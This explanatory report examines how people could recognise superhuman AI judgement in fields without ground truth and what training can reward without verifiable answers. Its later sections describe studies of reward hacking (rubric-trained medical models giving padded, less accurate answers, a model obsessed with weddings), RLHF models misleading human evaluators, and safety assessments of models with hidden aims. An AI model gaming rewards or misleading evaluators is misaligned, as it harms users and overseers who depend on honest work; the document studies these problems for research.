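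## Valued domains with no accepted ground truth

A biopsy can settle a disputed diagnosis, but much of politics, ethics, art and philosophy has no such check, for different reasons. A national strategy has consequences, but they come late and only once. In justice, ethics and art, people disagree about what a good result would be. Philosophical questions and choices about what to research may well have right answers, but there is no accepted way to establish them.

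In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen classifies domains by how outsiders can judge their experts. He calls a domain obvious if an average adult can see whether its experts succeed, as a driver can see whether a mechanic has fixed the car. A subtle domain has no such test, though outsiders can sometimes judge it through its links to an obvious one. Few people can assess particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it and their reactors work. A domain with neither a test nor a link is a cognitive island, where only an expert can recognise another expert. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are among the most likely examples.

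A domain can stop being subtle. Nguyen counts number theory as subtle because he cannot tell a good proof from mechanically generated garbage, but he now could with a proof checker.

### Strategy and institutions

In October 1962 the US government discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy's military chiefs wanted to attack. Kennedy instead ordered a naval blockade and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, and the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles. Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, called the outcome the greatest defeat in American history. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had also favoured an air strike, later attributed Kennedy's success to "plain dumb luck".

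The peaceful outcome does not prove Acheson wrong. Suppose an excellent strategist avoids war in 90 per cent of such crises and a mediocre one in 70 per cent. If a given strategist is equally likely to be either, one peaceful outcome raises the probability that the strategist is excellent only from 50 to 56 per cent. It would take 12 peaceful outcomes in a row to reach 95 per cent, and no country has that many comparable crises.

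A superhuman strategist might correctly work out what the other side fears and recommend a concession that looks weak to every general. When it gave the advice, nobody could tell whether it came from better judgment or from timidity.

Thirty years after the 1962 crisis, Russian officials revealed that nuclear warheads for short-range weapons had already been in Cuba, which American planners had not known. An invasion would have been much more dangerous than LeMay thought. This corrected one premise of his argument but did not show how likely the blockade had been to work. Advisers can also commit to predictions during a crisis, such as how an opponent will answer a letter, and evaluators can score those like any other forecast.

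Institutions are even slower to show their effects, and a country tries one constitution at a time. Researchers can still test some rules on a small scale. From 1993 India reserved a third of village council leaderships for women, and in some states officials chose the villages at random. Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo compared the reserved villages with the others and found that female leaders invested more in what women had asked for, such as drinking water. Nobody can run this kind of comparison on a supreme court or a central bank, because a country has only one of each.

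### Disputed standards in justice, ethics and art

Suppose that a court uses a program to predict which defendants will commit another crime, and that two groups reoffend at different rates:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged as high risk | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 200 | 80 |

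The program seems fair in one sense, because 60 per cent of the people it flags in each group reoffend. It also flags 60 per cent of the reoffenders in each group. But it wrongly flags 40 per cent of the people in Group A who do not reoffend (200 of 500), and only 10 per cent of those in Group B (80 of 800). Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2016 that an imperfect program cannot make all three percentages equal across groups that reoffend at different rates.

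A more skilful program cannot settle which kind of equality justice requires, but some comparisons do not depend on the answer. If a program identified more reoffenders than any judge and wrongly flagged fewer people in both groups, most people on either side of the dispute could accept that it was better.

In ethics, people can disagree about whether an act is wrong at all. Around 1785 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay arguing that sex between men harmed nobody and should not be a crime. In England it was punishable by death. Bentham never published the essay, and many educated people of his time would have taken its conclusion as a sign of depravity. A morally superhuman adviser would presumably reach some conclusions that seem just as wrong to people today.

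Advice can also seem shocking because it is bad, and bad advice can seem enlightened. In the early twentieth century many educated people supported eugenics, and in 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation by eight votes to one. Most people now think Bentham's judgement was better than that of the eight judges, but they are using present moral standards, which a superhuman adviser might also reject.

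The factual claims in a moral argument are easier to check than the moral ones. Bentham answered the claim that same-sex relationships made men weak by pointing to the soldiers of ancient Greece. Eugenicists relied on claims about heredity that turned out to be largely false. An adviser who gets such facts wrong is unreliable, whichever moral theory is right.

Art also lacks an accepted ground truth. When Ornette Coleman brought free jazz to a New York club in 1959, the conductor Leonard Bernstein was enthusiastic, but the trumpeter Roy Eldridge, a master of an older style, thought Coleman was faking. Coleman won the Pulitzer Prize for music in 2007, and his lasting reputation among musicians suggests that trained listeners could find something of value in his music. But his success also helped change what musicians listen for, so later admiration is not an independent check on Eldridge's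 verdict. Studies of audience preferences would have missed this change because they record taste at a single time.

### Philosophy

Many philosophers once accepted that knowledge is justified true belief. Suppose someone looks at a clock that, unknown to her, stopped exactly 12 hours ago. Her belief about the time is true and she has a good reason for it, but she does not seem to know the time. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples of this kind in a three-page paper, and most philosophers soon agreed that the definition had failed.

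Philosophers could recognise the refutation, although hardly any of them had thought of it. A counterexample in philosophy works much like a witness of error in mathematics, except that people have to share the same intuition about the case. Replacing the refuted definition of knowledge has been much harder. Philosophers have proposed many new definitions since 1963, and none has won general acceptance.

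In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 52 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the mind is physical, and 32 per cent accepted or leaned towards the opposite. If the question has an answer, at least about a third of these specialists are wrong, despite years of training and argument.

A superhuman philosopher might produce the correct theory of the mind and convince only some of the profession. Others would reject the theory because one of its premises seemed absurd to them, as they might reject an ingenious but false theory. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith points out that analytic philosophers agree more about what counts as a good argument or a forceful objection than about the big questions. So a machine could be widely recognized for its objections without anyone knowing whether its own conclusions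 were true.

### Scientific research as a mixed case

Carlsmith divides research by how people can evaluate it. Some research aims to improve a single number, such as a program's error rate. In what he calls normal science, people have to interpret results, but experiments or mathematics can show that an interpretation is wrong. In conceptual research, people can evaluate claims only by thinking and arguing about them. Most scientific projects include more than one of these kinds.

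Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ASI-Bench*, a benchmark released in August, tested how far AI agents can carry out research as they get less help. More than 40 experts spent over 31,000 hours preparing 60 projects in 11 fields. In one project, the agent gets measurements of a pattern that changes over time and has to predict its later state. The data, the required results and the scoring stay the same at all four levels of guidance:

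| Level | What the agent is told | Mean score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | The equations and the full procedure for solving them | 50.9 |
| B2 | The kind of problem and suitable methods | 29.1 |
| B3 | Only the goal and the data | 26.6 |
| B4 | The same as B3, plus irrelevant information | 27.0 |

The means cover 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. The best score at B3 was 51.6, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting. Newer models would probably do better.

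Most of the loss came from removing the detailed procedure. Removing the method as well lowered scores by only another 2.5 points. Zhou and colleagues conclude that agents have more trouble turning a method into working research than choosing one. But the second drop may also have been small because the hints at B2 were too loose to help much. In the pattern project, those hints suggested several alternative methods. The agents also used 59 per cent more tokens (the units of text they process) at B2 than at B1, so they were working hard to fill in the missing steps.

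Despite its name, which refers to artificial superintelligence, the benchmark could not show that an agent was superhuman. It gives no human scores. Every project needs a reference answer that the organisers can reproduce, so a perfect score would mean matching results people already know how to obtain. People also choose the scientific question at every level, including B3.

Often no one can check in advance whether a research question is worth pursuing. In 1995 the University of Pennsylvania demoted the biochemist Katalin Karikó, who had repeatedly failed to win grants for turning messenger RNA into medicine. Her later work with Drew Weissman made the main RNA vaccines against covid-19 possible, and the two won the 2023 Nobel Prize in medicine for it.

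The reviewers had reason to doubt RNA, because it breaks down easily and can provoke the immune system, and many ideas with such problems fail. In 1995, a machine's recommendation of RNA would have looked like any other recommendation of an unpromising idea. Even now, nobody knows what the same money and effort would have achieved in other fields, or how many abandoned proposals would have succeeded if someone had pursued them after they were rejected.

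### Judging the safety of future AI

Research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, is also only partly measurable. Public benchmarks exist for deception and some other common failures, and Anthropic used them to study whether AI agents could train these failures out of models. But no benchmark can establish that a much more capable future model will be safe.

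*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) classifies the overall safety assessment as a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task. This assessment estimates the chance that a new model is not secretly pursuing aims of its own. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, but people can still judge some fuzzy tasks well. For example, they can tell whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to define what a bus looks like. A task is hard to supervise when human judgement about it is systematically flawed.

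The most direct way to test whether a model is dangerous would be to release it where it could do serious harm and see what happened. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* calls tasks that would need this kind of test "unsafe to verify". Researchers instead combine indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty and measurements of a model's internal activity, and have to judge how much weight to give each result.

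Even if every study is sound, reviewers can combine the results wrongly. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of having hidden aims, a study would miss such aims half the time, and ten studies find nothing. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model has hidden aims falls to about 0.02 per cent. But suppose all ten rest on one assumption about how models work, which has a 10 per cent chance of being false, and none of them can detect hidden aims if the assumption is false. The chance is then about 2.5 per cent, a hundred times higher. Reviewers could check each study carefully without noticing the shared assumption.

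Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes by AIs doing research to be harder to spot than human ones. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AIs may also make mistakes that no human colleague would. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested for scheming. A superhuman safety researcher might also rely on concepts that no reviewer understands, so that its correct arguments would look to the reviewer much like confident mistakes.

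Other sciences have recovered from long periods of bad judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance, the aether, until Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research cannot count on such corrections, because a wrong assessment could put a dangerous system into use before anyone finds the error.

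Carlsmith is more optimistic, mainly because he expects less of the work to be conceptual. He thinks the kinds of experiments researchers already do may be enough to build an AI system that does alignment research as well as the best people, and that this system could then help with the conceptual work. He agrees that the final judgement about whether to trust the system is partly conceptual. The main disagreement is therefore over how much has to rest on that judgement before anyone can check it.

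### If there is no fact of the matter

Some philosophers deny that there are moral facts. J. L. Mackie opened his 1977 book *Ethics* with the sentence "There are no objective values." If he is right, no machine can be morally superhuman in the sense of knowing more moral truths than any human. Even more people hold a similar view of art, that things are beautiful only to somebody.

"Superhuman" would still have a meaning relative to a chosen standard. Once the court in the earlier example chooses one, such as catching the most reoffenders for a given number of false alarms, a program either beats every judge on it or does not. Only the choice of standard would have no correct answer. Mackie himself spent much of his book on what kind of morality would serve human purposes, and a machine could be better than people at working that out.

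This view also does not apply to every domain without a ground truth. The blockade of Cuba made war either more or less likely than an air strike would have, even though nobody can find out which.

### Recognising a better answer after an argument

Michael Cholbi argued in 2007 that moral experts are of no use to anyone, because only non-experts need their advice and non-experts cannot tell who the experts are. Nguyen replies that hardly anyone is a complete novice in ethics, and that experts also need advice, for example about their own blind spots.

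If people rate an adviser by how often the adviser agrees with them, they can recognise an equal but never a superior. Nguyen answers that they can also consider how they came to agree. In one of his examples, an academic adviser keeps challenging a student's views with new arguments, and the student usually decides on reflection that the adviser's arguments are better than his own. In another, a friend points out details in works of art that the narrator had missed but sees as soon as she mentions them. The student and the narrator both have good reason to think the other person is more expert than they are.

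Gettier's paper fits this description well. Bentham's essay is a harder test. A reader in 1785 who already cared mainly about harm might have been persuaded, but one who thought scripture had settled the question would have had little reason to be. Nguyen accepts this limit. He writes that someone with fairly good moral judgement may be able to choose a good adviser, but a member of the Ku Klux Klan will probably choose one who makes his views worse. He calls the result a runaway echo chamber, which can trap people who are sincerely trying to improve.

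Nguyen also agrees with the philosopher Sarah McGrath that morality has no test, equivalent to an eye exam, that people with opposed views would all accept. Someone could therefore be right to regard a machine as a better moral judge than herself but be unable to show this to people who disagree with her.

People who cannot follow an argument have to look for other signs of who is right. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between two experts: their arguments, the opinions of other experts, credentials, signs of bias and track records. Even without understanding the objections, a novice can notice that one expert answers all of them and the other never manages to. Goldman considers this a fallible sign of greater knowledge, but warns that a polished debater can create the same impression. AI models are very polished, and in the quiz experiment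 with paid persuaders, Claude was more persuasive than the humans even when it argued for wrong answers.

Counting opinions has a similar weakness. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he says, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond his word. Agreement among a thousand copies of one AI model may add almost as little. *A Paradigm for Your Thoughts* argues that Goldman's criteria work well in fields with an established way of doing research but are unusable in fields without one, which include most of the fields in this section where people would need the criteria.

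An experiment on safety research shows that discussion may do little to bring experts into agreement. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten safety researchers score 135 proposals for experiments, all written by a Claude model. Four researchers scored each proposal separately, then discussed their disagreements in two pairs and revised their scores. The experiment tested whether a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair.

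The two pairs' judgements matched 53 per cent of the time before the discussions, hardly better than a coin toss, and 49 per cent afterwards. Agreement rose, from 59 to 68 per cent, only for judgements that the researchers held with strong confidence, and there were only 65 such comparisons after the discussions. Talking cleared up some misreadings, but if argument generally made the better answer obvious, the two pairs should have agreed more often overall.

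### Carrying trust over from checkable tasks

Readers often trust a textbook on string theory because of who wrote and reviewed it, without following the equations. Carlsmith calls this process-focused evaluation, and suggests doing the same with AI systems. Suppose people can grade physics problems of levels 1 and 2 but not level 3. They could train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. Success would be some evidence that a model trained on the first two levels could be trusted on the third.

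Human experts give reason for caution, because success in one checkable field does not always carry over to a neighbouring one. Linus Pauling won the 1954 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. He later promoted large doses of vitamin C against cancer, but two controlled trials of oral vitamin C at the Mayo Clinic found no benefit.

Baig and colleagues used the safety proposals to test AI models. They kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would agree with that preference 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to chance, although they were among the leading models on general tests of agents. Being good at checkable tasks had apparently not made them as good at judging research.

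Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and as with grandmasters' grades for chess moves, a low score need not mean poor judgement. But Baig and colleagues also found that swapping the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 points, an inconsistency that is a fault whatever the right preferences are.

Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can directly measure whether trust carries over to a task nobody can grade. They and Carlsmith suggest approximating that test as closely as possible with tasks whose answers only some people know. For example, physicists from other fields could use an AI system to try to reproduce recent results in string theory that were not in its training data, and string theorists could then check the answers. Success would show that people can get correct research from a system whose work they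 cannot judge directly. It would be weaker evidence about philosophy or long-term strategy, where no specialists know the answers.

This gap matters for how much people should let AI systems decide. Letting an AI govern a society is different from letting it drive a car, because people can compare a driverless car's crash record with their own. An AI adviser could build up a record on forecasts and small policy trials. But voters who deferred to it in a situation like the Cuban missile crisis would be assuming that the same skill extended to a decision where they would never see how the alternatives would have turned out.

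## What training can reward without a ground truth

Developers can use the same kind of measure to train a capability and to test for it. Programs that learned Go or Generals.io by self-play trained on wins and losses, and developers later used wins and losses to measure how strong the programs were. Nobody can score a diplomatic strategy or a philosophical theory this way, so developers who want a model to improve at those have to reward something else.

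### Learning from an automatic check

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task, gets a reward and becomes more likely to repeat what earned it. A reward is verifiable if a program can compute it by checking the result, without a human opinion. A round of training on mathematics problems has three steps:

1. The model writes several solutions to each problem. It makes some random choices, so the solutions differ.
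2. A program compares each final answer with an answer key and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, it runs tests instead.
3. The training software adjusts the model to make solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

In a common version, the adjustment depends on each solution's advantage:

advantage = its reward − average reward of all solutions to the same problem

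If two of eight solutions are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right solution has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Training therefore needs problems the model can already solve some of the time.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on 5,000 competition problems for less than three hours on eight graphics processors. The model's score on a standard mathematics test rose from 71.6 to 79.8 per cent.

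Developers also have to test the check. *UI-Mate* (2026), which describes agents that operate a computer, requires each check to reject the untouched starting state and accept a state in which the task is finished. A check can meet both requirements and still not match the instruction, and a model may then learn to exploit it.

The check doesn't depend on how the model found its answer, so it can reward a method that no human has thought of. As long as some of the problems are too hard for people, the reward doesn't limit the model to human level. A proof checker can reward a proof that nobody has found, whereas an answer key covers only problems that somebody has solved.

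### How an imitator can beat its teachers

Language models first learn to imitate people by predicting the next word of human writing. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) describes several ways such a model can still do better than the people it imitates.

One way a model can outperform the people it learns from is by averaging out their individual errors. Suppose 40 per cent of chess players find the best move in a position, and the rest divide evenly among six worse moves. A model that copies the players plays the best move 40 per cent of the time, but one that always picks the most popular move plays it every time. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on game transcripts and found that it sometimes outplayed everyone in its data. This happened when the players were rated up to 1,000 or 1,300, but not up to 1,500. Averaging also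 can't correct a shared mistake, so if 60 per cent of players make the same bad move, a model that picks the most popular move will always make it too.

A model can also outperform individual people by combining what different people know. People mostly write about their own subjects, so a model that imitates everyone answers questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about insects like an entomologist. It can be better than any one person across all subjects, but not necessarily better than the hydrologist on water. To beat the best specialist on a single question, it would have to connect facts that no one person knows, or find a pattern in people's observations that they had missed. In 2023 Cunningham could not name a clear question that a model could answer and no human could. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) describes similar routes, but its framework does not cover models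 discovering skills that none of their teachers had.

### Rewards from ratings and rubrics

People can often recognise good work that they could not have produced, and a reward model makes use of this. Raters see two answers to the same request and choose one. The reward model learns to give every answer a score *r* that predicts their choices:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

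The formula has the same form as the one for Elo ratings. In training, the reward model replaces the answer key and scores far more answers than people could read.

A model trained this way can search until it finds answers better than any the raters could write, but only if the raters would recognise them as better. Cunningham cites an experiment in which people preferred such a model's summaries to human-written ones 70 per cent of the time, although the human writers may not have been aiming at the raters' criteria. The reward model also averages out some of the raters' inconsistency, which can be large. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that identical texts had received ratings across the whole scale. But the reward model reproduces any bias the raters share, so if they all like confident answers, a longer search will find more confident answers.

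A rubric splits quality into written criteria, such as whether an answer tells the patient to call an ambulance. A language model judges which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is usually a simple fraction:

reward = points for the criteria met / points available

Several experts can contribute to a rubric, so a model trained on it may combine more knowledge than any one of them has. But the model gets no reward for a good idea that the rubric's writers did not anticipate.

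Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama also tried using their partitioned labels as a training signal. These labels come from specialists who can only rule answers out. They used the estimated accuracy to choose between designs for an AI agent, which improved its performance. A system trained on such a signal could outperform every individual specialist, but could not exceed the panel's combined knowledge.

### Does progress follow ease of checking?

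In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei claims that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five helpful conditions: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and it can rank solutions instead of just passing or failing them. Willison (2025) quotes a similar claim by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who calls verifiability the most predictive feature of a task and says what matters is how well a model can "practice".

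Later results mostly agree with this. By September 2026, models had reached 94 per cent on FrontierMath, and two months later AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis. That same month, the best model averaged only 82 per cent of what Epoch AI expects of its employees on tasks such as writing research articles.

Some of the pattern comes from how people measure progress. Wei supports his claim by noting that AI has solved most benchmarks, but he also says that benchmarks rarely become popular unless their answers are easy to check. If models had improved just as much at philosophy, there would be no comparable record of it.

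RNA is an exception because a computer can score a predicted RNA structure about as quickly as a predicted protein structure, but in 2024 the RNA predictions were still far worse. This was partly because laboratories had measured so few RNA structures. A model also needs a large supply of problems with known answers for training, and Wei's conditions do not include this.

Ease of checking seems to speed up progress without being essential to it, at least up to the level of competent professionals. Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose steeply within 13 months, although people have to judge every project. Some parts of those projects are easy to check, such as whether a file opens. That is less true of literary style, yet after further training, a model's imitations of famous authors won over expert judges.

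### What happens when models train hard for approval

A reward can be a good guide to ordinary answers and a bad guide to the highest-scoring ones. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model has three possible answers. The reward is 60 per cent true quality and 40 per cent an irrelevant feature:

| Answer | How often the untrained model gives it | True quality | Irrelevant feature | Reward |
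|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Suppose the model writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. With a single answer, the average quality is 0.74. With four, it rises to 0.84 because the model usually keeps the first kind of answer rather than the second. With 100, it falls to 0.47 because the rare third kind has usually appeared and has the highest reward. The average reward keeps rising, from 0.55 to 0.61 to 0.64.

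Leo Gao and colleagues found the same pattern in 2023. The reward kept improving during training, while the score from a stronger "gold-standard" reward model peaked and then fell, according to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Developers can collect new ratings and retrain the reward model, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this only slows the problem and helps less each time. *AI Finds A Way* describes an extreme case in which a GPT model turned every text into a wedding party because its reward model gave weddings high scores. In a more ordinary case, a reward for length alone reproduced most of the apparent benefit of training on human ratings, according to a 2024 finding cited in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026).

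In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human ratings, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), also fools people. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a program. After the models were trained, evaluators approved their work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, though the work was hardly more often correct. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by about 24 points for the stories and 18 for the programs.

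This well-known result is weaker than it looks. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original study's software had cut most of the stories so short that only about one in eight still contained the answer. The reward model had not seen the stories at all, so it could reward only arguments that sounded good. When the researchers supplied the full stories and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent as the reward rose. When they cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not test human evaluators. They also accept that training for approval can teach a model to mislead. But their result suggests that ratings and real quality can rise together when the reward model has enough information to recognise a right answer.

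*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that approval of a model's answers rose after it was trained on ratings, with more than 80 per cent receiving the top rating. The answers also contained more empty rhetoric, vague qualifications, unsupported claims and statements that were true but misleading.

The clearest recent failures involve rubrics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to train a model to answer medical questions. Three leading models compared its answers with those it had given before training. They preferred the trained version on 86 per cent of the questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained version on 78 per cent when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90 per cent of the points in the rubrics were for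 including something, and less than 9 per cent were for getting facts right or leaving something out.

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a small model's rubric score on medical questions rose from 26.6 to 32.1 during training, while its score on physicians' criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case. If a reward adds up points for separate criteria, a model can make up for missing vital advice by adding easy details. The researchers then grouped the criteria, gave points only when an answer met every criterion in a group, and specified faults that would cancel a group's points. With this reward, the score on the physicians' criteria still fell, but only to 36.8.

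Writing was an exception. Two judges that saw no rubric preferred the trained model's writing to the untrained model's almost every time. But the judges in both rubric studies were language models, so the result may reflect a preference they share with the model that supplied the reward.

Other remedies try not to reduce quality to one number. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that some aspects of quality got worse as the total score rose. They made training more stable by comparing answers on each aspect separately. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Coach*, replaced the score with written advice, and their models did better on unfamiliar open-ended tasks.

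### Do checkable tasks improve uncheckable ones?

Skills transfer from one checkable task to another. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model on mathematics alone with a verifiable reward. Its average on four tests of other skills, such as following instructions, rose from 45.7 to 53.2. When they instead trained the model to imitate a stronger model's solutions, the average fell to 29.0 or lower. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), training on 1,700 programming tasks raised a model's scores on six outside benchmarks by 4.7 to 20 percentage points.

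Transfer to open-ended work is weaker. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, found that models trained on mathematics were worse at conversation and creative writing than models trained with a reward model, but the models differed in other ways too. Yin, Fu and colleagues removed most of those differences by starting from the same model each time and using the same number of training prompts:

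| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Conversation, AlpacaEval | Conversation, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, automatic check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Questions from many subjects, answers checked by a model | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics made the model much better at conversation. Some of the gain may only reflect that the starting model had never learned to converse, so almost any training would have helped. The improvement also levelled off. Another model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, scored about the same, at 30.3 and 65.0.

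The transfer from conversation to mathematics was stronger. The model trained on conversation did almost as well at mathematics as the model trained on mathematics, even though its training never compared its answers with a key. Yin, Fu and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may already encode something about correct reasoning. Language models judged the conversation tests and may share the reward model's preferences, although a second judge ranked the trained models in the same order. Developers can combine the two kinds of reward, and the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a study in which a mixture worked better than either alone.

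### Unseen progress or a stall

A model trained mainly on mathematics, code and other checkable work could become a better strategist or philosopher than any human if skill transfers well enough, but nobody could show that it had. Without that transfer, progress in strategy and philosophy may stall near the best work that raters can recognise.

The gains outside mathematics and the rapid rise on the Remote Labor Index favour the first possibility, though neither shows performance above that of the best humans. The plateau in conversation favours the second, as does the finding by Baig and colleagues that two leading models were close to chance at judging proposals for safety research. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 perform about equally well on benchmarks but differ on Epoch AI's own work, so skill at checkable tasks does not determine skill at other tasks.

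Partial transfer would explain all of these results, but it could still be enough to make a model better than its judges. Experiments scored by judges can't show whether it is, because a model that had surpassed them might seem to have stopped improving at their level.

Researchers could get around this by treating a checkable subject as if it were uncheckable. For example, they could train two chess models on grandmasters' ratings of moves, never on game results, and give one of them extra training in mathematics and programming with verifiable rewards. Games between the two would show whether the extra training improved that model's chess, and games against the grandmasters would show whether either model had surpassed its raters.
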